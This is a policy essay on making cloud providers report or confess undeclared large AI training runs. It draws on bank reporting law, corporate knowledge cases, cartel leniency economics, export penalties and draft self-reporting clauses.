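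*Cox* concerns copyright, where judges created the liability for helping, so it does not decide how a court would apply a criminal law on accomplices or a future law on training runs. But the majority said that Congress usually spells out liability for another's wrong when it wants to impose it. The safer way to reach a provider that merely knows what its customer is doing is to require the provider itself to report, as American law requires banks to report large cash transactions. Keeping quiet is then the provider's own offence, and nobody has to prove that it wanted the customer to succeed. Without such a duty, a provider has little legal reason to read its own alerts. Sotomayor made the same complaint about *Cox*, saying it left the company free to abandon its warnings and suspensions altogether.

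### Adding up what employees know

Often no single employee knows all three facts. An engineer can see that the cluster is training a model, a salesperson has heard that the customer wants to avoid the authorities, and a lawyer knows what the rules require. *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) is the leading case on whether a company knows what its employees collectively know. In it, the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a bank whose customer split his withdrawals.

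On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough went to the bank's Prudential branch and gave one teller between two and four cheques made out to cash. Each cheque was for less than $10,000, but each time the teller handed over a single sum of more than $10,000. Banks had 15 days to report cash transactions above that amount. This bank reported none of McDonough's until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

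The bank argued that it had no fair warning that several small cheques could make one reportable transaction. The court replied that the regulations defined a transaction by the physical transfer of cash, regardless of the number of cheques.

Prosecutors charged the bank, McDonough and two former head tellers. The judge directed an acquittal on a conspiracy charge, and McDonough and both tellers were acquitted on the other charges. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts.

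The judge had told the jury that the bank knew whatever any employee knew from doing their job. She added that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, another knew a second part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The law also required the failure to report to be wilful. The jury could find this if an employee had wilfully failed to report, or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. She told the jury to consider how the bank taught its staff the law, checked that they followed it and responded to information it received.

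On appeal, the bank argued that this allowed a jury to convict it for poor internal communication. The First Circuit upheld the instructions, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not escape liability just because no single employee knew all the facts.

The evidence showed much more than poor communication. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and had once deliberately left one unreported because McDonough was "a good customer". Staff suspected that he was splitting the sums on purpose and speculated that he was a bookmaker. In a May 1983 memo, the bank had told branch managers and head tellers to add up a customer's transactions over a day. Another internal memo, written after an investigation, concluded that anyone managing the branch must have known that "something strange was going on".

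The First Circuit also held that the jury could treat the bank's later conduct as evidence of its state of mind at the time of the offence. On 7 August 1984 the bank learned that law enforcement was investigating McDonough, and its branch manager and head teller were told directly that his transactions were reportable. The bank still had time to report his 31 July withdrawal but did not. A provider's conduct in the week after its first serious warning may therefore be some of the best evidence of what it knew in the months before.

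Later courts have disagreed about how far to take this. In *United States v. LBS Bank-New York* (1990), a federal judge in Pennsylvania accepted that a company has the combined knowledge of its employees but refused to combine their intentions. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a civil case about false claims for government money, the appeal court in Washington, D.C. rejected collective knowledge. It objected that the theory could make a company liable even if no individual in it had a guilty state of mind. But in 2015, in the prosecution of the utility Pacific Gas and Electric over pipeline safety, a federal judge in California accepted that employees' combined knowledge could show that a company had wilfully disregarded a duty.

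The disagreement arises largely because the offences differ. Reporting laws and pipeline rules place a duty on the company, so it makes sense to ask what the company as a whole knew. Fraud involves deceiving someone, and it is strange to find a company guilty of that when none of its employees meant to deceive anyone. Lawyers also dispute what the Bank of New England case proves, because the jury heard strong evidence against individual employees. The conviction may have rested on that evidence, although the acquittal of both head tellers makes this less likely.

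The Export Law Blog notes that the export regulations don't explain when a company, as opposed to an employee, knows something. It was discussing a case in which BIS charged Amplifier Research with acting with knowledge. A checker should therefore look for one person who knew about both the training and the missing declaration, and rely on collective knowledge only if no such person can be found. The argument from collective knowledge is stronger if the law requires the provider itself to report, because the case then resembles the bank's.

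### How the four cases grade

The four cases to grade come from the earlier estimates and examples of split runs. The second column of the table is for a checker who has only the contract, the invoices and a record that the provider never asked about a declaration.

| Case | Starting grade | Evidence that would raise it | Evidence that would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One negotiated order for 145,000 chips | Careless | A declaration clause that managers removed from the contract | A convincing forged declaration |
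| 20 accounts at one provider | Careless | Work orders connecting the accounts; a sales email suggesting the split | Separate owners and payers, which the provider verified |
| 190 accounts across ten providers | Did not know | An alert about 19 matching accounts that an employee read and closed | None needed |
| One shell account with 290 chips | Did not know | A waived ownership check; an email naming the real customer | A full set of false documents |

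If the customer bought the computing power in one negotiated order, nobody at the provider can credibly deny knowing about training on this scale. Not asking whether the customer had declared the run is careless at best, and it doesn't take much more to reach wilful blindness. For example, if the provider's lawyers drafted a clause requiring proof of declaration and a sales director removed it because the customer objected, the provider had reason to suspect the run was undeclared and acted to avoid finding out. If its staff then told inspectors that the cluster was for answering users' questions, the provider took part in hiding the run.

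The size of a training run does not show that the provider knew it was undeclared if the provider had no reason to suspect the customer. If the customer had declared its previous runs and told the provider that it had declared this one too, the provider may have believed it. A checker should find out whether the provider asked its other large customers for proof. Exempting only this customer would be much worse than never having had a procedure for requesting proof.

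A developer could split a training run across 20 accounts at one provider. It would pay about $48 million through each account, enough for a negotiated contract, but each would stay below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The provider could therefore truthfully say that it knew of 20 lawful training clusters. To be an accomplice, it has to know that the accounts belong together. Its engineers would probably find out if they had to connect the clusters, since separate customers seldom ask for fast links between their machines. A provider that connected them without asking why would be careless.

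Shared payment details or a shared registered address would help to prove the link, but both can have innocent explanations. Companies that use the same reseller may all pay through it, and hundreds of unrelated companies can share a registered address. Evidence that the same person negotiated several of the contracts is stronger, because the provider's sales staff would have dealt with that person. The most damaging evidence would be that a salesperson suggested splitting the order to stay below the threshold. That is active help with a specific offence, which meets even the strict tests in *Taamneh* and *Cox*.

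This case is the closest to McDonough's cheques, but his bank knew that all of them came from one man. Here, the billing department may know that the accounts share a payer while the engineers know that they share a network. Under the Bank of New England instructions, the provider would know both. A court that rejects collective knowledge would want evidence that one person had connected the two facts.

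If a developer splits a training run across 190 accounts at ten providers, each provider sees only a tenth of it. American courts faced similar facts with cash in the 1980s. The First Circuit listed several cases in which a customer bought cheques for just under $10,000 at different banks, in one case at 14 institutions, and the courts found that nobody had to report the purchases. It also cited its own decision in *United States v. Anzalone* (1985), which held that a bank committed no crime by failing to report split transactions, because the bank didn't know that the customer was splitting them. The Treasury's amendment of April 1987 kept this limit, requiring a bank to add up a day's transactions only if it *knows* that they are by or for the same person.

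Collective knowledge does not help here, because it combines what the employees of one company know, not what ten companies know. But each provider might have learned enough on its own. Its 19 accounts could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at peak speed, so a provider that linked them all would have had reason to think the group was above a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. If its software matched the accounts and an employee dismissed the alert without investigating, the provider was careless. If a manager believed the match was real and had the software turned off, the provider was wilfully blind. A broker who placed all 190 orders could have taken part even if all ten providers were innocent.

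An order for 290 chips from one shell account gives staff little reason for suspicion, and it hides an undeclared run only if the law sets a very low threshold for declaring runs. Nearly all the useful evidence concerns the customer's identity. If the provider waived its ownership check, the checker should ask who approved the waiver and whether other customers of that size had to complete the check. A clerk who skipped it during a busy week was careless. An account manager who skipped it after recognising a banned developer's name in the correspondence was wilfully blind, and one who suggested using the shell company took part in the concealment.

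An outside warning can also raise the grade. According to GW Thompson Law, BIS concluded from another company's notice that Unisol, a camera exporter, knew its sales were illegal. The law firm questions this because the charging letter didn't establish whether anyone at Unisol had read the notice. In *Cox*, by contrast, more than 163,000 notices did not make the provider liable. But that case was about whether the provider intended to help customers infringe copyright, whereas BIS was concerned with what the exporter knew.

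An unread automatic alert among thousands is weak evidence that a cloud provider knew about undeclared training. An alert that an employee opened, commented on and closed is much stronger evidence, and the comment may show directly how much the provider knew. Checkers should therefore ask for each alert's history as well as the alert itself.

A provider has a crime to confess only if it took part or was wilfully blind, and even then it depends on the law. Some offences require intent as well as knowledge, and NYU notes that criminal liability in export cases requires wilfulness. A careless provider may owe a civil penalty for breaking a rule on customer checks, but immunity from prosecution would do little for it. A provider that did not know can offer only evidence about its customer. Once it receives a serious warning, each further month it accepts rent makes its claim of ignorance harder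 to believe.

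## Estimate whether the provider gains by confessing first

A provider that helped to hide a training run, or was wilfully blind to it, can either keep quiet and collect the rest of its rent or confess to the authorities before anyone else does. Leniency works only if confessing leaves the provider better off. Anyone judging a case or drafting the rule can estimate this from five numbers, though some of them are hard to obtain.

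### The sums for silence and confession

If the provider stays silent, it keeps the remaining profit on the contract but risks a sanction:

value of silence = remaining profit − sanction × chance of punishment

Another party may confess, with a chance of q. If nobody does, the authority may still find the run through inspections or power readings, with a chance of p. Together:

chance of punishment = q + (1 − q) × p

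If the provider confesses, it gives up the remaining profit. It also bears the cost of confessing, which is the other business it loses plus whatever penalty the leniency rule leaves in place. Confession therefore pays when:

chance of punishment > (remaining profit + cost of confessing) ÷ sanction

In this invented example, a provider has known for some weeks that a customer's run is undeclared. It expects another $0.2 billion of profit from the contract, about a fifth of the rent for the reference run. The sanction would cost it $3 billion, confessing would cost $0.5 billion, and the authority has a 10% chance of finding the run without a confession.

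If the provider is sure that nobody else will talk, it loses $0.1 billion on average by staying silent ($0.2 billion of profit minus a 10% chance of losing $3 billion) and $0.5 billion by confessing, so it stays silent. Confessing becomes the better choice once the overall chance of punishment passes 23%, which happens when q, the chance that someone else talks, is above about 15%.

| Change to the example | Confession pays if q is above |
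|---|---|
| No change | 15% |
| Sanction of $1 billion | 67% |
| Chance of detection of 20% | 4% |
| Cost of confessing of $0.1 billion | 0% |
| No profit left to collect | 7% |

With a sanction below $0.7 billion, confession would never pay in this example, even if punishment were certain. Doubling the authority's own chance of detection helps a great deal, so leniency is a poor substitute for inspections.

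The provider's remaining profit from the contract shrinks every day, so confessing becomes more attractive towards the end. By then the model is nearly finished, and the authority can punish the developer but can't prevent the training. An authority that wants to stop training runs needs providers to confess early, when they still have a lot of profit to lose.

### Who else could confess

The developer is the most obvious other party that could confess, but it is unlikely to do so while the run is going well. If the finished model is worth $5 billion to it and the other numbers are the same, no chance of punishment is high enough to make confessing worthwhile. That changes if the run fails, the money runs out, the founders fall out, or the authorities are already investigating the developer for something else.

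A provider can come close to proving the developer's offence with its invoices and cluster readings, because the authority can check its own register and see that no declaration arrived. The developer will find it harder to prove the provider's offence, because it can show where it trained the model, but the provider can reply that it thought the developer had declared the run. If the developer confesses without an email or a side agreement showing what the provider knew, the provider will lose a customer but probably not $3 billion.

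A race to confess therefore needs at least two parties that know about the offence and can each prove the other's part in it. If only the provider has proof, it has no reason to hurry, and if it has no proof, it has little to trade for leniency.

Two providers that knowingly share a split run fit this description better than a provider and a developer do. Suppose that both face the numbers in the example, that each has the other's emails, and that if both confess at once, each has an even chance of being first. The second to confess loses its customers and pays the full sanction. The average results for one of the providers are:

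| | The other stays silent | The other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| It stays silent | −$0.1 billion | −$2.8 billion |
| It confesses | −$0.5 billion | −$2.0 billion |

Neither provider gains by confessing if it expects the other to stay silent, or by staying silent if it expects the other to confess. The risk of coming second raises the break-even value of q from 15% to 33%. Each provider's choice depends on how far it trusts the other, so a rumour of an inspection could start a race to confess even if the law and the evidence stayed the same. Scott Hammond, a former senior cartel prosecutor at the US Justice Department, said its amnesty programme worked this way, by setting up a race that made cartel members mistrust each other.

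More parties make a confession more likely. If ten providers share a run and all know it, each has to worry that one of the other nine will confess. If each of those nine independently has just under a 2% chance of confessing, q reaches 15%. But in the earlier example of 190 accounts, the ten providers probably don't know about the run. The broker who placed the orders does, and may be the only party with evidence against everyone.

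Employees could also report the run, and a purpose-built cluster needs engineers, salespeople, lawyers and managers. If 40 people know that the run is undeclared and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 18%, which is above the break-even point in the original example. This estimate is rough because it treats employees as independent, when in fact they share bosses, bonuses and loyalties. Still, counting the people who knew is probably one of the more useful things a checker can do.

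### What economists have worked out

Economists have mostly studied leniency in cartels. Spagnolo explains in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* that, unlike a crime committed alone, a cartel requires several parties to cooperate. They can't enforce their agreement in court, so they have to trust each other, and leniency weakens that trust.

Massimo Motta and Michele Polo found in a 2003 model that leniency makes prosecution easier, which should deter cartels. But leniency also reduces the fines that cartel members expect to pay, which makes forming a cartel cheaper. Whether leniency does more good than harm depends partly on how well the authority could catch cartels without it.

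Spagnolo's models focus on betrayal. A firm that secretly undercuts its partners can report the cartel at the same time and escape the fine, which makes betrayal more profitable and joining a cartel riskier. Spagnolo found that if the reporting firm also received a reward, leniency could in principle deter every organised crime that depends on reputation, at no cost to the authority.

In a 2008 paper, Joseph Harrington separated three effects of leniency on cartels. Leniency weakens cartels by letting a firm that betrays the others avoid the fine, and by making firms race to confess when they think an investigation is about to succeed. But it also strengthens cartels, because a member that might obtain leniency later expects to pay less in fines on average. A generous rule can therefore make the original offence look safer to a firm that is confident of confessing first.

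The argument from betrayal is the weakest for cloud providers. A provider that reports its customer loses the rent, whereas a cartel member that undercuts its partners takes their customers and earns more for a while. A provider could come closest to that gain by collecting several months' rent in advance and then reporting the training run, but the authority could seize the money.

In *The Effectiveness of Leniency Programs when Firms choose the Degree of Collusion*, Emons (2020) lets firms choose how much to collude, with more collusion bringing higher profits but a greater risk of detection. If the firms are patient enough, leniency has no effect or may even increase collusion. A provider and a developer have a similar choice, because a smaller hidden training run earns less but is harder to find.

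Robert Innes, an economist who studied lone offenders, stressed that people who report themselves early can repair the damage sooner. This benefit matters more for undeclared training than for price-fixing. A cartel's customers have already overpaid by the time anyone confesses, but inspectors who hear about a training run in its second week can stop it before it produces a usable model.

### When leniency helps the crime

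A hidden training run resembles an illegal sale more than a cartel. The buyer wants computing power and secrecy, the seller wants money, and they may deal only once. *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions* (Buccirossi and Spagnolo, 2005) found that a badly designed leniency rule can make such deals possible.

Their main example is bribery. An entrepreneur has an investment that will pay off only if a bureaucrat does her an illegal favour. She pays him first, and he can then do the favour, do nothing or report her. At the end, the authority audits them with some probability. If they have made records of the deal, an audit convicts them both, and each loses the gain and pays a fine.

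Without leniency, the entrepreneur doesn't pay the bureaucrat, because she can see that he would have no reason to do the favour once he had the money. She could threaten to report him, but he would ignore the threat because she would then have to pay her own full fine.

Suppose the law now cancels the fine of anyone who reports. If the bureaucrat cheats the entrepreneur, she pays no fine if she reports him but risks an audit if she stays quiet. This makes her threat to report him believable, so he does the favour. After that, she doesn't want to report him, because she would lose the investment. Both deliberately keep records of the deal, accepting a higher risk of conviction because the records let them enforce it.

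The threat works if the reduced fine is no larger than the full fine multiplied by the chance of an audit. Buccirossi and Spagnolo call leniency moderate if it reduces or cancels the fine but never pays a reward, as in most cartel programmes. They find two ways to avoid the problem:

- the rule leaves both parties' reduced fines above the fine they would expect to pay by staying silent; or
- the rule pays at least one party a reward larger than the most it could expect to gain from the deal.

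Denying leniency only to the buyer doesn't solve the problem, because the seller can then deliver first and use the threat of confessing to make the buyer pay. Buccirossi and Spagnolo also show that paying part before delivery and part after doesn't make any further deals possible.

In computing, the reversed order might mean that a provider agrees to host an undeclared run and file a false declaration for a $0.5 billion profit, which the developer will pay at the end. As before, the sanction is $3 billion, the chance of detection is 10%, and nobody else knows. If the developer refuses to pay, staying silent costs the provider $0.3 billion on average, so it will report if confessing costs less. If the developer pays, staying silent is worth $0.2 billion on average, so the provider will report only for a larger reward.

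A rule that gives the provider full immunity, with little lost business, falls between those two points. The provider will report if the developer cheats it and keep quiet if the developer pays. Knowing this, the developer pays, so the leniency rule helps the provider collect its money.

If confessing costs $0.5 billion, as in the first example, the provider's threat to confess is not credible, because it would rather write off the debt. The costs that stop a provider from confessing also stop it from using confession as a threat. Anyone who lowers those costs to encourage confession should know that, within some range, the provider reports only if the developer cheats it.

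How much this matters in practice is uncertain. The developer and the provider can write an ordinary contract for the chips, and a court would enforce the rent but not the silence. If they expect to do business again, each also has a reason to keep its side of the deal without any threat. But Buccirossi and Spagnolo report that moderate leniency can strengthen repeated deals too. Without leniency, the seller's best way to cheat is to run off with the money. Leniency would lead the buyer to report such a seller, so a seller that wants to cheat has to give up the deal and report first, which earns it less.

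Unlike the parties in the bribery model, who decide whether to create evidence, a cloud provider also produces invoices and emails whether it wants to or not, so a developer has plenty of material to hold over it. But convicting the provider would take proof that it knew the training was undeclared, and the two sides might not put that in writing unless they wanted leverage over each other. A checker who finds a signed side letter about a missing declaration should ask why anyone kept it.

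Many people dislike paying wrongdoers, which is probably why most cartel programmes stop at immunity. The United States does pay people who expose fraud against the government, under the False Claims Act. A cloud provider's reward would have to exceed what it expected to earn from the run. That could mean paying hundreds of millions of dollars to a company that helped to break the law, which few governments would find easy to defend.

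### What happened when people could confess

Nobody can count the cartels that escape detection, so it is hard to tell whether leniency reduces their number. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because researchers can see every cartel that forms. *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which 390 people in Stockholm and Rome played for money.

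Each player ran an imaginary firm with one competitor and chose a price in every round. If both charged the competitive price, each earned 100 points. If both charged the price that maximized their joint profit, each earned 180. A player who secretly undercut that price could earn 296 and leave the other with 20. Players could form a cartel by agreeing to discuss prices. In the versions with a cartel law, the authority had a 10% chance of discovering a cartel in each round and fined each member 200 points.

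Some groups played without any cartel law. Others faced fines but no leniency. In a third version, a player who was the only one to report was immune from the fine. In the last version, the lone reporter also received the other player's fine as a reward.

| | No law | Fines only | Leniency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs without a cartel that formed one in a given round | 72% | 32% | 18% | 22% |
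| Share of pairs in a cartel, on average | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Cartels that a member reported in a given round | – | 9% | 51% | 94% |

Leniency roughly halved the number of cartels compared with fines alone, and made members much more likely to report. Average prices were lower than under fines alone but not lower than with no law at all, mainly because the cartels that survived were more stable. Prices fell to the competitive level only in the version with a reward. Leniency for hidden training runs may similarly stop the careless deals and leave the ones between parties that trust each other.

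Under leniency, 70% of players who undercut their partner also secretly reported the cartel. Of the players who found that their partner had undercut them but hadn't reported, only 48% reported the cartel, although it would have cost them nothing. So most of the reports came from players who were already profiting from betrayal, which a cloud provider can't easily do. In the version with fines only, 29% of players whose partner had cheated them reported the cartel even though they had to pay the full fine. Some people will pay to take revenge, so a developer that falls out with its provider may be more dangerous than its financial incentives imply.

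The experiment leaves out much of what matters to a real company, such as lawyers, shareholders and other customers. Its players also had the same information and faced the same fines, whereas a provider and a developer differ in both.

*Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller 2009) is the best-known evidence from real cartels. The US Justice Department made its corporate leniency policy much more generous in 1993, and Miller used the complete set of indictments and similar charges from 1985 to 2005 to see how the number of cartels it discovered changed around that date. If leniency both exposes cartels and discourages new ones, discoveries should jump and then decline as fewer cartels remain to be found. Discoveries followed this pattern, and Miller's statistical tests were consistent with better detection and stronger deterrence. This evidence is still indirect, because it relies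 on a model to infer undiscovered cartels from those the department found.

According to Bigoni and colleagues, a similar study of Europe by Steffen Brenner found no significant increase in deterrence after the European Union introduced its first leniency programme in 1996. His data end in 2003, so he could say little about the revised programme the EU adopted in 2002.

The programmes also need an authority that firms fear. Applications were rare for years in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Turkey, and Chile waited several years for its first. Where firms fear the fine, the first to confess can gain a great deal. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reports that MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing the European truck cartel. The European Commission fined the other truck makers €2.93 billion.

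By the OECD's count, leniency applications then fell by more than half between 2015 and the early 2020s. Many competition lawyers blame private lawsuits, since immunity from the authority's fine doesn't protect a firm from customers who sue for damages. Firms in international cartels also have to confess in many countries at once. Both raise the cost of confessing in the formula. Others suspect that authorities came to rely on confessions and did less investigating of their own, which would lower the chance of detection. Leniency may also have worked, leaving fewer cartels to report.

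We can't tell from the number of applications which explanation is right, because each predicts a fall. Spagnolo and Marvão warn in *Cartels and Leniency* that authorities may use leniency to win many convictions at the expense of deterrence. For a rule on training runs, the likely effect of private lawsuits is the easiest to plan for. A developer's investors might sue a provider that reported a run, and the provider's other customers might sue over leaked information.

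### What a caught provider would pay

Export controls are the closest guide to the penalty a provider might face. Each violation of the US export regulations carries a maximum civil penalty of a few hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations can also bring criminal fines and prison sentences. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100, the 145,000 chips for the reference run are worth about $4.5 billion, so the theoretical maximum civil penalty could be around $9 billion if BIS treated the chips as the transaction.

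Actual penalties are far smaller. In 2023, the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei about $1.1 billion of drives without licences. Cadence resolved its case for $140 million in 2025. With a sanction of $300 million, the provider in the invented example would never gain by confessing. Even if the cost of confessing fell to $100 million and punishment were certain, it would only break even. Under a leniency rule backed by fines of this size, few large providers would probably confess.

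A company that depends on American chips has more to fear from losing its supply. In April 2018, BIS barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. Within weeks, ZTE had stopped its main operations. It paid a $1 billion penalty and put another $400 million in escrow to have the ban lifted. A ban on new Nvidia chips would be about as serious for a specialist AI cloud, although the cloud could keep renting out the chips it had.

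### Nvidia's limit on renting to Chinese firms

A provider can also lose its chips without any government order. Nvidia has told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from customers outside China, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*. Nvidia's sales staff told them this verbally, apparently without an official document. The limit applies worldwide, but only to new and future contracts. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* dates it to the summer of 2026.

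On 17 November, CNBC reported that Nvidia would not sell chips to customers that rent more than half of their graphics processors to Chinese companies. The report cites two unnamed people, and neither Nvidia nor BIS responded to CNBC's requests for comment, according to UA.News' *Nvidia restricts chip sales over China leasing*. Mint reports that Nvidia also warned buyers that both they and Nvidia could face legal action if the Remote Access Security Act became law.

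The reports disagree on whether the limit applies to chips, revenue or services. A provider that charges Chinese customers more than others could stay within a limit on chips but exceed the same limit on revenue. According to TechRadar, a Singapore cloud company told the Financial Times that strict enforcement would "definitely hurt business" because international customers outside America were hard to find. Nvidia has cut its list of approved Asian buyers by more than half this year.

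The limit makes a hidden run harder for the checker to uncover. A provider close to 50% has a reason to accept a shell company's claim to be Singaporean, since finding the Chinese owner would push it over the limit. If the provider later confesses, it also reveals to its chip supplier that it broke the condition of sale.

Whether a cutoff by Nvidia encourages confession depends on which providers it would cut off. Suppose that losing the supply of new chips would cost the provider in the first example $1 billion. If Nvidia cuts off only providers that the authorities catch, the sanction rises to $4 billion, and the break-even value of q falls from 15% to 8%. If Nvidia also cuts off providers that confess, the cost of confessing rises by $1 billion too, and the break-even value rises to 36%. A loss that follows both capture and confession makes silence more attractive, because a provider can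 avoid the loss only by staying silent.

Chinese demand for foreign computing strengthens the temptation. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips sells for about $600,000 internationally but reportedly sold for about $2.8 million in China in October 2026. Customers facing that price at home will pay foreign providers a large premium. Enforcing the Remote Access Security Act could require Asian cloud providers to verify customers and obtain licences, according to JPMorgan, as reported by NDTV Profit. These requirements would raise the chance of detection and might encourage confession more than Nvidia's limit does.

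### When the provider owns part of its customer

Hyperscalers can hold very large stakes in the developers they host. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion, after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025.

If the provider owns shares in the developer, confessing costs it more, because reporting an undeclared run would lower the developer's value. A 1% fall in a $135 billion stake is $1.35 billion, more than the full rent for the reference run. The stake would also lose value if the authorities caught the developer some other way, so the loss can be treated like a chip ban that follows either outcome. In the invented example, a $2 billion loss raises the break-even value of q from 15% to 49%.

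These providers have less reason to confess than others, and they are also the ones able to host the largest runs. But their investment can help the checker, because investors often receive reports on the developer and sometimes have a board seat or a right to attend board meetings. A provider that studied the developer's plans before buying shares will struggle to claim that it knew nothing about the developer's biggest training run. Investors can also press the developer to declare the run late, which is quieter than confessing. A late declaration would serve the agreement's purpose fairly well if it still came early enough.

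This suggests that a rule should treat a provider's shares in its customer as a reason for closer inspection, though it is not evidence that any of these companies has hidden a run.

### Customer trust

A provider that reports one customer may worry that others will leave, because customers expect discretion as well as computing. How many would leave probably depends on what the provider reported and how it found out. Honest developers have little reason to object if a provider reports a false declaration on the basis of its own invoices, but they would have good reason to leave if the provider had been reading their code.

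The risk is greater for specialist AI clouds, which depend on fewer customers. CoreWeave earned about $1.2 billion, or 62% of its 2024 revenue, from Microsoft. Reporting its main customer could put such a firm out of business, and no realistic leniency rule would compensate it. But a firm with one big tenant would also struggle to claim it didn't know what that tenant was doing, so it has the most to fear from an inspection.

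If only one provider reports its customers, hidden runs will move to the others. If all providers have to report, a customer gains nothing by switching, so the loss of trust hardly affects whether a provider gains by confessing.

### A home state that wants the run

A provider may have broken several laws, for example by hosting an undeclared run on chips that also needed an export licence. Immunity from one authority doesn't bind the others. FREE Policy Briefs recommends a single office where companies involved in corruption can report different crimes together and receive leniency for all of them. Without a similar office, a provider's lawyers may advise it not to confess to any authority.

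The problem is harder under an international agreement, because the provider's own government may be protecting the run. The provider then has little to fear at home, and a foreign authority can reach only the provider's assets abroad. If those assets limit the sanction to $0.5 billion in the invented example, the provider never gains by confessing.

Confessing to foreigners may even be a crime for a Chinese provider. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A provider that reported a training run to American inspectors could therefore face a worse punishment at home than any the inspectors could waive.

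Foreign pressure works better on providers in third countries. Washington can cut off an Indonesian or Malaysian data centre's chip supply whatever the host government thinks of the training run. It has much less influence over a Chinese state-owned cloud that uses Chinese chips. Individual employees are the people most likely to report a run there, and they would need a safe way to contact inspectors and perhaps a way out of the country.

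## Write the self-reporting rule

Most providers that come across an undeclared run will not have taken part in it. They will have suspicions about a customer, and immunity means little to a firm that has committed no crime. A firm that helped to hide the run will probably say nothing without immunity. The rule has to work for both, and it can borrow from three existing systems. Banks must report suspicious customers, and the law protects them when they do. Exporters that discover their own violations can disclose them and pay a smaller penalty. Cartel members can escape the fine by confessing first.

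| | Bank reports | Export disclosures | Cartel leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty or choice | Duty | Choice | Choice |
| Subject of the report | A customer's conduct | The firm's own breach | The firm's own offence and its partners' |
| Benefit to the firm | Protection from lawsuits | Lower penalty, sometimes no prosecution | Immunity for the first to confess |
| Main weakness | Too many reports | Uncertain benefit | Little effect without fear of being second |
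| Grade of knowledge it suits | Did not know (once warned), careless | Careless | Wilfully blind, took part |

The draft clauses below assume a law that requires a declaration for any run above 10²⁶ FLOP. "The authority" means whoever receives the reports.

### A duty to report for providers that only suspect

> **Clause 1.** Before a customer can use more than 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the provider must obtain either the customer's declaration number or a signed statement that the customer's work is not part of a run that needs a declaration. The authority must confirm within two working days whether a declaration is genuine and covers the order.

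A provider can quickly check with the authority whether the customer has declared the run, which the provider's own records can't show. If it skips the check, it can't easily claim ignorance later.

The rule applies at a twentieth of the reporting threshold, or about 580 H100s running at full capacity for 100 days. At that level, all 190 accounts in the earlier example of a split run would have to sign a statement. A customer can still lie, but the provider can then check the statement against its cluster readings. A developer might also reuse the number from an honest declaration for a second run, so the authority has to compare the order with the declared size and dates.

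> **Clause 2.** A provider that knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a customer is carrying out, or has tried to order, any part of an undeclared run must notify the authority within three working days. It must send its records within 30 days.

The wording comes from the American rules for banks. A bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. "Reason to suspect" covers a bank that had the facts but was too careless to suspect anything. If the wording were only "knows", a provider could avoid the duty by not thinking about what it saw.

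Banks must also report attempted transactions. A similar rule for cloud providers would cover a customer that withdraws its order when asked for the declaration, which matters because that customer will probably try another provider next. Banks normally have 30 days to file, or 60 if they can't identify a suspect. Thirty days is nearly a third of a 100-day training run, so the clause requires a short first notice, with the full records to follow.

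The drawback is that banks report too much. A bank may be fined heavily for missing a launderer but usually faces no penalty for filing an unnecessary report. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year and about 4.7 million in the next. The United Kingdom received around 870,000 in 2023–24. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of their reports. That figure probably understates how useful the reports are, because the institute wants lighter rules and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank.

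Computing would produce far fewer reports. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the world had enough AI chips for about 27,000 clusters at the trigger in Clause 1. If each cluster prompted a report every year, the total would be under 1% of the American banks' figure. The stock of chips has grown since then, but not nearly enough to change the comparison.

The greater risk is that a provider reports all its big customers to protect itself, which would give the authority only a list of large AI companies that it already has. The authority should therefore require each report to state what made the provider suspicious and what it did to check. It should also tell providers which reports were useful, because banks often complain that they never get this feedback on their own reports.

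> **Clause 3.** Nobody may penalise a provider, sue it or cut off its supplies for making a report, unless the provider knew the report was false. The provider may not tell the customer about the report.

American law protects a bank from civil lawsuits over the reports it files, but courts have disagreed about whether the bank must have acted in good faith. In 1997 a federal appeals court in Atlanta required a good-faith suspicion. Two years later a federal appeals court in New York held that the law does not require good faith.

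Unconditional protection would be a mistake in computing, because a hyperscaler could use a report to interrupt the training of a rival it hosts. But a strict good-faith test would let a developer keep the provider in court for years over its motives. The clause therefore removes protection only for a report the provider knew to be false. It protects the provider from the consequences of reporting, but not from a penalty for its own part in the run.

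The clause covers supplies because Nvidia's reported limit on Chinese customers could discourage a cloud provider from reporting a Chinese customer. This part would be difficult to enforce, because a chip maker with more orders than chips can find another reason to delay a provider's order.

> **Clause 4.** After notifying the authority, the provider must preserve all its readings from the cluster and keep the job running for seven days. It must then suspend the job, unless the authority tells it in writing to continue.

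An American bank commits a crime if it tells a customer that it has reported them. A cloud provider can also keep its report secret, but it can't shut down thousands of chips without the customer noticing. If it leaves the chips running, it continues to assist the training run.

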